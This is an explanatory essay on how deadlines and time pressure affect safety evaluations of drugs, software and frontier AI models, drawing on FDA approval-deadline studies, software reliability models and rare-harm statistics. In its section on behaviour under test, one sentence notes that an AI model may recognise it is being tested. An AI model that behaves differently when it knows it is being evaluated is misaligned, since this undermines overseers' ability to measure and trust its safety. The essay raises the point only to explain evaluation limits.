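# How Time Pressure Affects Safety Evaluation: Evidence from Medicine, Software and AI

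## What a safety evaluation consists of and what a deadline can take away

A safety evaluation is the work a company, a regulator or an outside laboratory does to find out whether a product is safe enough to release, together with the resulting decision. Drug makers, software firms and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all carry out such evaluations under very different rules, and most do so under time pressure.

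A product judged safe enough can usually still cause some harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States, recognizes that every drug has adverse effects. Its draft guide for drug companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), counts a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions of use on its label. An evaluation can therefore fail by letting a harmful product through or by keeping a useful one from people who need it, even if only for a year.

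### Deadlines and time pressure

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues define a deadline as a target time for a decision or task, combined with a penalty for missing it. A small penalty is one consideration among several, but a large enough one outweighs all the others, including a regulator's caution and its reputation for safety. In the two decades before 1992, the FDA faced no time limit on its reviews of new drugs. That year Congress passed a law that set target dates for the agency's decisions and gave it fees from drug companies to pay for more staff.

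A decision-maker faces very different consequences for missing a deadline than for making a bad decision. Anyone can see that an agency is late, and a legislature can cut its budget soon afterwards. The consequences of a bad decision are uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. A software team with an announced launch date is in much the same position.

A deadline does not always have an effect. Carpenter and colleagues imagine a university dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes on a term paper before grading it. Professors who used to take 15 minutes will hardly notice. Those who used to take an hour will finish sooner (a timing effect) and may also give students less feedback (a quality effect). Finishing sooner does not necessarily lower quality, since the second half hour may have added little. Carpenter and colleagues then looked for both effects in the FDA's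 record.

Time pressure means having too little time for what a task demands. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2020), in *What do we know about time pressure in software development?*, treat it as a person's feeling that time is scarce relative to the demands of the work. But an evaluation can be short of time without anyone feeling hurried. For example, a team may work calmly through a schedule that has no room for a test that would take another three months.

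### Six parts of an evaluation

Suppose a town is about to open a new playground. Finding out whether it is safe takes several kinds of work.

- Running known checks: an inspector goes down a standard list and measures whether any gap between the bars could trap a child's head.
- Testing enough cases: the town invites eighty children of different ages to an open day, because a swing that holds steady for the first two may tip with the thirtieth.
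- Watching for long enough: someone comes back after the first winter to see whether the bolts have rusted.
- Searching for unknown failures: staff tell a group of ten-year-olds to play however they like, and soon find them standing on the roof of the slide.
- Interpreting results: two children slipped from the same ladder, and someone has to work out whether the ladder or that morning's rain was to blame.
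- Repairing and retesting: a carpenter moves a rung, and the inspector measures the gaps again, since the new position may have created a trap.

These jobs use time in different ways. A second inspector can halve the hours that the checklist takes, and a larger open day brings in more children at once, but extra staff cannot make winter come sooner. The search for unknown failures has no natural end, so a manager can cut it short without leaving an obvious gap in the records. Interpretation and repair come late in the process, so earlier delays tend to reduce the time left for them.

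Drug regulators distinguish explicitly between studying enough cases and studying them for enough time. An international guideline of 1995, which the FDA issues to companies developing drugs for long-term use, gives 300 to 600 as the usual number of patients, which is enough to detect delayed harms that affect between one patient in 200 and one in 20. The guideline separately recommends that 100 patients take the drug for a full year, because some serious harms may appear only after six months. That number is largely a judgement, based on the chance of detecting a harm of a given frequency and on what is practical. A company that treated 6,000 patients for six months would have many times the usual number but would learn nothing about a harm that begins in the eighth month.

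### How drugs, software and AI models reach release

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals. Before the first trial in people, it applies to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, describes the phases of trials that follow. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months to learn how much the body tolerates and which side effects appear immediately. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. It adds safety data but is too small to show whether the drug helps. Phase 3 takes 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. It tests the benefit and supplies most of the safety data, because a larger and longer trial is more likely to show rare or late side effects. About 70% of the drugs in Phase 1 get through it, as do 33% of those in Phase 2 and 25 to 30% of those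 in Phase 3. Multiplied together, these rates mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials get through all three phases.

The company then sends the FDA all its data, from the animal studies to the last trial. In the review that the FDA's *Step 4* describes, the agency has 6 to 10 months to decide once it accepts the application as complete. A physician and a statistician examine the clinical data, a pharmacologist examines the animal studies, and a supervisor in each discipline checks the work. Inspectors travel to trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data. The agency may call a meeting of outside experts, demand further studies, or settle the wording of the label, which tells doctors how to use the drug. Review takes far less time than the work before it. A diagram in the FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case, shows the work before human trials taking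 three to six years, the trials six or seven years, and review 6 to 12 months. Monitoring continues after approval, when far more people take the drug than any trial could enrol.

Most software can be released without a regulator's permission, though software for aircraft and medical devices is a well-known exception. Programmers write small automated checks alongside the code, and a server reruns all of them whenever someone changes a line. These regression tests show whether a change broke something that used to work. Colleagues read the new code, and testers also do exploratory testing, an open-ended search for failures that no existing check covers. Many firms then release a new version to a small share of users and watch the error reports before they release it to everyone. Because a firm can often repair a program after release, it can leave some of the monitoring until then, which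 a drug company can do only within limits.

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Its developer tests it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Specialists also probe the model by hand for ways to make it misbehave or give harmful help. Much of the labour goes into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated tries to get the model to show the most it can do. Without elicitation, a low score may reflect a poor test. Some developers also let outside organisations, called external evaluators, test the model, usually before release. These evaluators may receive a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that can differ from the one the public gets. The developer adds safeguards, tests again and usually decides itself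 whether to release the model.

| Part of the evaluation | Drugs | Software | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known checks | Standard toxicity tests | Regression tests | Benchmarks |
| Enough cases | Number of patients | Range of devices and inputs | Number of tasks and repeated tries |
| Long enough | Months on the drug | Staged release | Long tasks, monitoring in use |
| Unknown failures | Unexpected side effects | Exploratory testing | Expert probing |
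| Interpretation | FDA review | Deciding which faults block release | Judging whether a low score means low ability |
| Repair and retest | New dose, new label or further trial | Fix and rerun | New safeguards, new checkpoint |

### Three meanings of "faster"

A faster evaluation can mean different things. The simplest is compression, which means doing the same work in less calendar time. The FDA recently tried this with a pilot that offered reviews of one to two months for selected drugs. Its methods included closer contact with the company and rolling review, in which the agency reads parts of an application as they arrive. In principle, nobody skips a step. Peter Stein, who used to run the agency's Office of New Drugs, did not accept that so short a review was reasonable. *DIA*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes him as calling the timeline almost "an insult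 to the FDA reviewers". The pilot's future is unclear. In November, McGovern (2026) reported in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the agency had awarded 22 vouchers but none since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May, while the health department maintained that the pilot was still going.

Evaluators can also finish faster by doing less total work. For decades the FDA generally wanted two rigorous trials of a new drug, the second to confirm that the first result was not due to chance. In February 2026, Makary and a deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial would become the default (AP, 2026). They argued that better science had made the second trial unnecessary in most cases. Janet Woodcock, who led the agency's drug centre for about 20 years, agreed that two trials are not always needed. The FDA had already approved about 60% of first-of-a-kind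 drugs over the previous five years on the basis of one trial, and Woodcock expected the change to matter mainly for common diseases.

The third meaning of "faster" is deciding on weaker evidence. Whether the one-trial rule also fits this meaning depends on how much evidence the second trial used to add. Suppose that companies bring 1,000 drugs to their final trials and that 100 of them work. At the customary threshold, an ineffective drug passes a trial by luck one time in 40. If a working drug passes nine times in ten, a single trial lets through 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones. Two independent trials let through fewer than one useless drug on average, but only 81 working ones. The second trial therefore makes it a good deal more certain that a drug that passes works, but it takes more time and screens out nine working drugs.

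The June 2026 draft allows for this. The FDA wants confirmatory evidence alongside the single trial, such as proof that the drug corrects the known cause of the disease, and it warns that the customary threshold may be too lax for a drug that was unlikely to work to begin with. It also notes that two identical trials can share the same flaw, a possibility not included in the arithmetic. The end of the draft is more important for safety. There the FDA says that a trial good enough to show that a drug works may have too few patients, or treat them too briefly, to show that it is safe. Dropping an effectiveness trial can therefore unintentionally remove safety data, unless the company makes the remaining trial larger or longer.

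Elsewhere in the draft, the agency openly accepts weaker evidence. For severe or rare diseases without a good treatment, it may tolerate more doubt about whether a drug works, because the alternative is to delay or reject a drug that does. For example, it may accept a looser statistical threshold. This need not reduce the amount of work, since a regulator can decide early and require the rest of the evidence afterwards.

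### Rival expectations about speed

A deadline limits the time evaluators have to gather information, deliberate and consult others. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) connects this limit with the speed-accuracy trade-off, the tendency of quicker decisions to be worse, which biologists have observed even in ants and bumblebees. The paper also describes "tunneling", in which people short of time favour whatever solves the immediate problem over what will matter later. Many people expect rushed evaluations to let harm through, which assumes that evaluators would have used the lost weeks well. If the file would have spent those weeks in a queue, losing them does not weaken the evaluation.

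Others point to the harm done by waiting. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained that it took too long to approve drugs, and a patient with a fatal disease may die before a drug is approved. Many such patients have told the agency that they would accept less certainty in return for earlier access. Carpenter and colleagues expected to find more errors in decisions made just before a deadline, but they allow that deadlines could still do more good than harm if they make drugs available sufficiently sooner. Delay can also lower quality, since users keep running faulty software while a repair is being tested. Some pressure may even improve the work itself. Under the Yerkes-Dodson law, an old idea in psychology, performance rises with arousal up to a point and then declines. A team with little time is also less likely to polish what is already good enough. The case for speed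 is strongest when the product turns out to be good and people have no alternative, and much weaker when a drug treats a mild complaint that already has many treatments.

Another view is that the effect depends on the kind of pressure and on which part of the evaluation is cut. Kuutila and colleagues report a distinction between challenge pressure, such as an urgent and worthwhile goal, and hindrance pressure, such as an impossible schedule or constant switching between tasks. For the six parts of an evaluation, this view predicts little damage where machines or extra staff can make up for lost time, as with known checks, and serious damage where the work consists of waiting or unhurried thought. A weakness of this view is that hurried people may cut the part nobody will miss until later, rather than the part they can best spare.

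## What a shortened test can and cannot detect

A few formulas show when a company can make up for a shorter test by paying for more patients, testers or machines.

### Rare harms

If a harm affects each patient with probability p, the chance that a trial of n patients includes at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n patients escape it. For a drug that injures one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one injury is 26% in a trial of 300 patients, 63% in a trial of 1,000 and 95% in a trial of 3,000. Enrolling more patients can therefore compensate for a shorter trial, provided that the harm appears quickly.

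The same formula also shows how large the risk could still be after a trial with no injuries. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result, known as the rule of three, is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk after n patients without a case. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations, for example, can rule out only a death rate above 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples above 30 to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

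Drug regulators reason in the same way. An international guideline, published in Europe as the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), asks for 100 patients to take a long-term drug for a year. If none of them has a serious harm, the guideline treats that as reasonable assurance that the true rate over a year is no more than 3%. It expects about 1,500 people to take the drug in all, so a harm that affects one person in 500 could still go unseen. It does not expect trials to characterise harms rarer than one in 1,000.

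*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for medicines for rare diseases. By the rule of three, a harm that appears in none of 333 people could still affect almost one in 100. The overall median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. The 42 medicines that later left the market had not been tested on fewer people than the rest, but that group includes withdrawals for any reason, so the comparison is weak evidence about safety.

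Even a large trial can miss a large increase in a rare risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months, or 3,000 patient-years. If no patient's liver fails, the upper limit on the rate of liver failure is one case per 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure ordinarily affects one person in 100,000 a year, the drug could multiply the risk nearly a hundredfold and the trial could still have no cases. Lowering the limit to the ordinary rate would take 300,000 patient-years, which is possible in principle but far beyond a normal budget.

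Some statisticians object to relying on the upper limit at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious figure can lead to a bad decision later, and recommends combining the trial with everything already known. Suppose millions of people have safely taken ten drugs closely related to a new one. A regulator who treats 3/n as the expected risk might reject a useful medicine. If two of those ten drugs had damaged patients' livers, a trial in which none of 300 patients was harmed would be much less reassuring. Prior knowledge can therefore make up for some of the missing patients, but only for harms that somebody already has reason to consider.

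### Late harms

Latency is the delay between a cause and the appearance of the harm it does. If a drug injures one patient in 100, but never before the sixth month, a two-month trial will find no injuries, whether it has 100 patients or a million. The formula uses the chance that the harm appears during follow-up, the time evaluators watch each patient, and in this trial that chance is zero. A trial of 100 patients that lasts long enough for every injury to appear has a 63% chance of including at least one injury.

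Few harms follow such a strict timetable. If a tenth of the injuries appeared within two months, the early rate would be one in 1,000, and a two-month trial would need 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing a case, compared with 300 in the longer trial. Adding patients can therefore make up for a shorter trial when some cases appear early, but the number needed rises steeply as early cases become rarer. The guideline partly supports shorter trials, since the evidence available in 1995 suggested that most side effects first occur in the first few months, but it still calls for one-year data. The United States and Japan require these data before approval, while the European Union may accept them afterwards.

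Counting in patient-years can hide how briefly each patient was followed. A trial of 6,000 patients treated for six months and a trial of 1,000 patients treated for three years both supply 3,000 patient-years. If neither trial observes a particular harm, the rule of three gives both the same upper limit on its rate. But only the longer trial could detect a harm that begins in the second year.

Published records do not always show how long patients took a drug. Bouwman and colleagues report that 83 of 154 ordinary medicines for chronic use (54%) met the standard of 300 patients treated for six months. Only 14 had too few patients, and the public reports on the other 57 gave no number, so the 54% figure makes compliance look worse than the evidence warrants.

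Software can also fail late. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, studied four releases at Tandem Computers, whose customers needed systems that never stopped. The faults that customers found tended to involve conditions that testers could hardly reproduce, such as a very large system running continuously for months. Testers can sometimes make such a failure appear sooner by setting a clock forward or running months of transactions in a few days, but researchers can't speed up a drug's effects on a patient's liver in the same way.

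### Work that must happen in order

Suppose an evaluation takes one team 60 days. Twenty of those days must run in sequence, because the team has to find out why a test failed before repairing the product, and repair it before testing again. The other 40 days consist of separate checks that several teams can share. With k teams, the evaluation takes 20 + 40/k days. Two teams finish in 40 days and ten teams in 24. A hundred teams would still need 20.4 days, and no number of teams could finish in fewer than 20. The faster evaluation also costs more, since paying ten teams for 24 days costs as much as paying one team for 240.

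Fred Brooks, who had managed large software projects at IBM, described this limit in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. He gave debugging as an example of sequential work, which he compared to pregnancy because it takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned. He added that people who share a task must also spend time communicating. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk, and ten people form 45. These observations led to Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

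Whether newcomers help depends partly on how much work remains. Suppose five testers have 100 person-days of work left, which would take them 20 days. Five newcomers join, but for the first ten days they produce nothing and each takes up half of an experienced tester's time, so the team completes only 25 person-days. All ten then work at full speed and finish the remaining 75 in seven and a half days, for a total of 17.5 days. If only 50 person-days had remained, the original five would have finished in ten days, while the enlarged team would have needed 12.5.

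Brooks himself called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", and later work supports a narrower version. In the simulations in *Brooks' Law Revisited* (Hsia, Hsu and Kung, 1999), adding people to a late project always raised its cost but delayed it only when enough of the tasks had to be done in sequence. *A theorem of software engineering* (Meyer, 2019) goes further and argues that the law mostly describes bad management. Drawing on a survey of published studies and cost models, Meyer concludes that extra staff can shorten a well-planned project by at most about 25%.

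On that estimate, a 60-day project could shrink to 45 days, compared with 24 in the example. Much of the difference arises because the example assumes that teams can divide the 40 days perfectly. However, Meyer's limit concerns whole development projects, and some testing is much easier to divide than writing a program. For example, a company can run the same automated check on 500 rented computers without any of them needing to communicate with the others.

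### Searching for unknown faults

Testers looking for faults that nobody has described in advance usually find fewer each day than the day before. The Goel–Okumoto model (1979) describes this with the curve m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), where m(t) is the expected number of faults found by time t, a is the number testers would find if they never stopped, and b is the rate at which they find the remaining faults. If b is 0.1 a day, they find about a tenth of the remaining faults each day.

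In some projects, testers find faults slowly at first. Early tests may repeat what the programmers already did, or one fault may prevent testers from reaching others. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) gives an alternative, S-shaped curve for such delays, m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)). The table uses the same b for both curves.

| Days of testing | Faults found, Goel–Okumoto | Faults found, S-shaped |
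|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 59% |
| 40 | 98% | 91% |

Cutting testing from 40 days to 20 leaves only an additional 12% of the faults undetected under the Goel–Okumoto curve, but almost an additional third under the S-shaped curve. A manager therefore needs to know which curve applies, and often cannot know until testing is well under way.

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists strong assumptions behind the Goel–Okumoto curve, including that each remaining fault has a constant chance of being found and that repairs are immediate and perfect. The model also treats faults as independent and each unit of testing time as equally productive. Wood compared these assumptions with practice at Tandem and found that programmers kept adding new code and that repairs introduced new faults. Testers were less likely to catch these new faults because they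 retested less thoroughly than they had first tested. Independence held reasonably well except where part of the product was behind schedule and its programmers had not tested it properly. Such parts could contain a disproportionate share of the faults, so the model was least reliable where time pressure had been greatest.

Testing effort also varied. Machines stood idle when a serious fault or a scheduling conflict blocked the work, but the idle time still counted as calendar time. For one release, Wood could get no estimate from calendar time until week 15, when the model predicted 457 faults in total. Four weeks later it predicted 85. When Wood used the hours the test programs had run instead, the model predicted 48 and then 52. Testers and users eventually found 51.

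Even with the better measure of time, Wood found that predictions generally became stable only after about 60% of the test. Halfway through the 20-week test of another release, testers had found 75 faults and the model predicted 98 in all, which suggested that 23 remained. The eventual total was 134, so 59 actually remained. Cutting a test in half can therefore mean that more faults stay in the product and that the manager has no reliable estimate of their number. In a second paper, *Software reliability growth models*, Wood (1997) worried about such inaccuracies but kept using the models because they were easy to apply and the results seemed reasonable.

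### When another day of testing stops paying

Goel and Okumoto also used their curve to work out the best day to release a product. Nagaraju and Fiondella's *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model* gives the total cost of releasing at time t as c1·m(t) + c2·(m(T) − m(t)) + c3·t, where T is the end of the product's life. Repairing a fault costs c1 during testing and a larger amount, c2, after release. Each day of testing costs c3. Testing also delays the release, which has its own costs (*Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, 2009), and a company can include these in c3.

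The cheapest release time is t* = (1/b) × ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3), where ln is the natural logarithm. At that point, finding the faults that another day of testing would reveal saves as much as the day costs. Suppose a product has 100 faults, b is 0.1, each fault costs $10,000 more after release than before, and each day of delay costs $10,000. The company should release after 23 days, with about ten faults left. If delay costs twice as much, it should release after 16 days, with about 20 faults left. If each fault instead costs $100,000 more after release, it should test for 46 days and leave about one. If a day's delay costs $100,000 or more in the original example, the cheapest choice is to release without testing.

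Applying the formula during a real test is harder, because a and b keep changing as results come in. Nagaraju and Fiondella tried it on records of 397 faults, with costs chosen for illustration. Releasing the software as soon as the formula recommended it would have cost about 21% more than the true minimum. Waiting until the recommendation had held for 42 checks in a row would have reduced the excess to less than 1%. The calculation used a single data set and assumed that testing had found every fault by the time it ended, but the result still suggests that it is risky to stop at the first favourable estimate.

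A more serious limitation for safety work is that the formula gives every fault the same cost. Using an average cost is reasonable if testers are as likely to find a deadly fault as a misspelled menu. But if the deadly fault appears only after an unusual combination of events, it is more likely than the others to be among the ten left on day 23.

### Judgement, incentives and behaviour under test

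All these calculations assume that evaluators recognise every harm that occurs in front of them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. If doctors recognise only half the cases of an injury, the upper limit after a clean trial rises from 3/n to 6/n. Closer attention can also mislead. Hammad and colleagues describe trials in which a known side effect, such as a dry cough, reveals who is taking the real drug. Staff may then watch those patients more closely and record more problems of every kind. Deciding which problems the drug caused takes medical judgement.

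The release formula also does not specify who pays for the damage. In the example with costly faults, each fault does $100,000 of extra damage after release, and 46 days of testing is best for everyone combined. If customers bear nine-tenths of that damage, the company loses only $10,000 per fault and does best for itself by releasing after 23 days, so it can halve the test without miscalculating.

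Finally, the subjects of a test may not behave as they will later. People who volunteer for trials may be more health-conscious or sicker than other patients, and an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. If the volunteers are unusually resistant to a harm, enrolling more people like them narrows the confidence interval but leaves the estimated rate of harm too low.

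## Drug approvals decided just before a deadline

Congress first set a time limit on FDA drug reviews in 1992, so researchers can compare the agency's decisions before and after the change. Since 2008, they have argued about whether the limit made new drugs less safe.

### The review clock

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the FDA had 12 months from submission to decide on a standard new drug and six months to decide on a priority one, meaning a drug that treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy or significantly improves on existing treatments. After Congress renewed the law in 1997, the standard limit fell to 10 months.

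The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten. If it fell short, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in company fees, which paid for staff. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million a year that it spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Managers had much less reason to hurry once a deadline had passed because, as Carpenter and colleagues explain, a late drug could no longer count towards the annual target. A manager with one drug in its twelfth month and another in its thirteenth would do best to work on the first, which could still be on time.

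### Approvals bunch at the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues tested whether the deadline changed the FDA's behaviour by studying 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated an approval rate, the chance that a drug still waiting at the start of the month would be approved during it. They adjusted for staff numbers, the year of submission and the company. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, the rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth and twelve times the rate in the eighth. Before the law, approvals had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

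Standard drugs provide a sharper test because their limit moved. The table gives approval rates relative to the model's baseline.

| Month of review | No limit | 12-month limit | 10-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the limit did, and a change in the drugs is unlikely to explain that shift. The pattern is less clear under the shorter limit. The rate halved after the tenth month, but that drop could be due to chance, and the rate rose again in the thirteenth.

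The study covers only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so it cannot show whether the deadline also led to hasty rejections. Rejecting a drug is often the less risky way for the agency to meet a deadline, because it leaves the remaining work to the company.

### Safety problems after approval

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether bunching was harmless, as it would be if reviewers had finished their work and were simply signing off on time. Of the drugs approved close to a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

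The longer study by Carpenter and colleagues, published in 2012, covered 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. It compared the later history of drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with that of all the rest. The statistical model controlled for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same disease and the company's previous approvals. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. Companies were also somewhat more likely to stop selling a dosage form of these drugs, but that difference could be due to chance.

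An odds ratio of 3.3 means somewhat less than 3.3 times the risk. If 5% of other drugs later receive a black-box warning, about 15% of those approved near the deadline would. The estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors compatible with odds ratios from 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and from 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The range for withdrawals is so wide because few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons.

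### Labels and outside advice

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm from hurried approvals arises in the last tasks of a review, when the agency consults outside experts and settles the label. Two more months would not be long enough for another large trial, but they could give the agency more time for these tasks. If the label omits a dangerous interaction with a common antibiotic, for example, doctors may prescribe the two drugs together.

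In a 2003 survey by the health department's Inspector General, some FDA staff complained that they had too little time to review and debate applications. Both staff and inspectors worried that deadlines were reducing consultation with advisers and encouraging the agency to "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process".

These advisers sit on advisory committees. Carpenter and colleagues examined 26 committee meetings from 2008 and found that all of them discussed the drug's label, and only two did so cursorily. A drug reviewed without a meeting therefore usually misses a serious discussion of its label. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those with a deadline were significantly less likely to have gone before a committee than those without one. Drugs approved close to the deadline also seem to have had fewer meetings than other drugs, but the difference was significant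 in only one of two models.

This is weak support for the explanation. Much else changed at the FDA after 1992. Committee meetings also take time to arrange, so holding one may delay a drug's approval past the deadline. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then be less likely to have had a meeting. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism.

### The FDA's objections

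The FDA immediately disputed the 2008 paper. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, researchers would have few other drugs to compare them with. But only about 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's data were approved near a deadline, so the two sides were evidently classifying drugs differently.

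Carpenter then corrected the data. In a 151-page memo, he admitted that he and his co-authors had missed four or five black-box warnings, and added that the FDA had missed many too. In the corrected figures that KFF Health News reports, severe problems affected 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The conclusion still held, but those percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few cases, disputes over a few approval dates or warnings matter a great deal. If three of the 13 had actually been approved at another time, the comparison would have been 12% against 6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

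Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made a similar reply to the 2012 paper in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the 2012 paper's data still contained several clear errors and that it left out obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. After correcting the data and adding variables of their own, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship between time constraints and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had also written the agency's reply to the 2008 paper, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

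The most worrying confounder is how difficult a drug is to review. If a trial produces a few ambiguous liver results, reviewers will probably take longer and finish close to the deadline, and the drug may well cause safety problems later no matter how long they take. The 2012 model adjusted for a drug's novelty and the disease it treated, but these are only rough indicators of difficulty. Carpenter and colleagues also compared closely matched drugs, but they acknowledge that matching cannot remove differences they did not measure.

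FDA officials have since argued that most later problems cannot be detected during review. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that serious safety events were more common among priority drugs and among those that already had a black-box warning at approval. RAPS reports that drugs with an initial warning were nearly four times as likely to receive another. Other easily quantified information from the review generally did not predict later safety problems. If nobody could have foreseen a problem, a few more weeks of review would not have prevented it. However, the study is weaker evidence about the value of unhurried discussion, which is hard to quantify.

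The law does not seem to have made new drugs more dangerous overall. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after 1992 and found no significant difference in how often they received black-box warnings. But the law also paid for more reviewers, who may have made other approvals safer, and this could have masked any harm from approvals near the deadline.

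Nobody seriously disputes that drug approvals bunch just before deadlines, a pattern Throckmorton himself described. The estimate of a sevenfold increase in withdrawals is too imprecise to rely on, and the disputed data alone are not enough to determine whether approval just before a deadline has a smaller effect on safety.

### A separate test

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, examined 222 drugs, including biologics (medicines made from living organisms), that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Half the drugs had been on the market for at least 11.7 years by the end of the study. By then, 71 of the 222 (32%) had at least one new safety event. The events were three withdrawals, 61 black-box warnings and 59 FDA safety communications.

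Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1), counting warnings, withdrawals and FDA safety communications together. According to Modest (2017), in *Primary Care Corner with Geoffrey Modest MD*, "near" meant within 60 days, and 52 drugs qualified. The increase is smaller than the 2012 paper found for black-box warnings and withdrawals, but slightly larger than it found for safety alerts. The result is only partly independent of the 2012 paper, because both studies include drugs approved from 2001 to 2007, but a different team assembled the data and used a broader measure of harm.

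The study also found that the 54 drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had 0.46 times the safety event rate of drugs with longer reviews (interval 0.24 to 0.87). A review that ends on day 180 of a six-month limit is both short and close to its deadline. If the two effects multiply, as they normally do in this type of model, such a drug would have 0.87 times the event rate of a drug with a longer review that ended well away from its deadline.

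A review can be short without being rushed. Reviewers may finish a complete application with clear results in five months, but still have questions about a confusing one in the tenth. The drug with clear results would probably have been safer under any timetable, so the finding does not show that shortening a review makes a drug safer. But it is evidence against using the length of a review to measure how careful it was. A better measure would be how much work remained at the deadline, which none of these studies observed.

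### Rushing without a formal deadline

Regulators also seem to hurry when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year, but approvals did not rise before either holiday in countries that do not celebrate it. Officials probably want to finish pending work before a break.

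Drugs approved in December later drew about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The American estimate on its own fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the European estimate had stronger statistical support. Drugs approved in December also drew about 10% more reports each when the month's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher.

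This study deals with one form of confounding better than the work on formal deadlines. Companies might time their submissions of risky drugs so that the decision falls in a busy December. To check, Cohen and colleagues calculated when each American drug would have been due if the FDA had met its target exactly. The excess in reports appeared only among drugs approved in December, not among those due then. Reviewers could still have left harder cases until the end of the year, but the drugs approved in December were no more novel than the rest. Allowing for market size did not remove the difference either.

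Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The lower figure is based on 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse-effect reports per drug. A 20% excess adds about 18,500 reports, 7.6% of which involve a death, and Cohen and colleagues attribute all of those deaths to the rush. The estimate is only a rough indication of scale, because doctors, patients and companies report adverse effects that they only suspect and fail to report many others.

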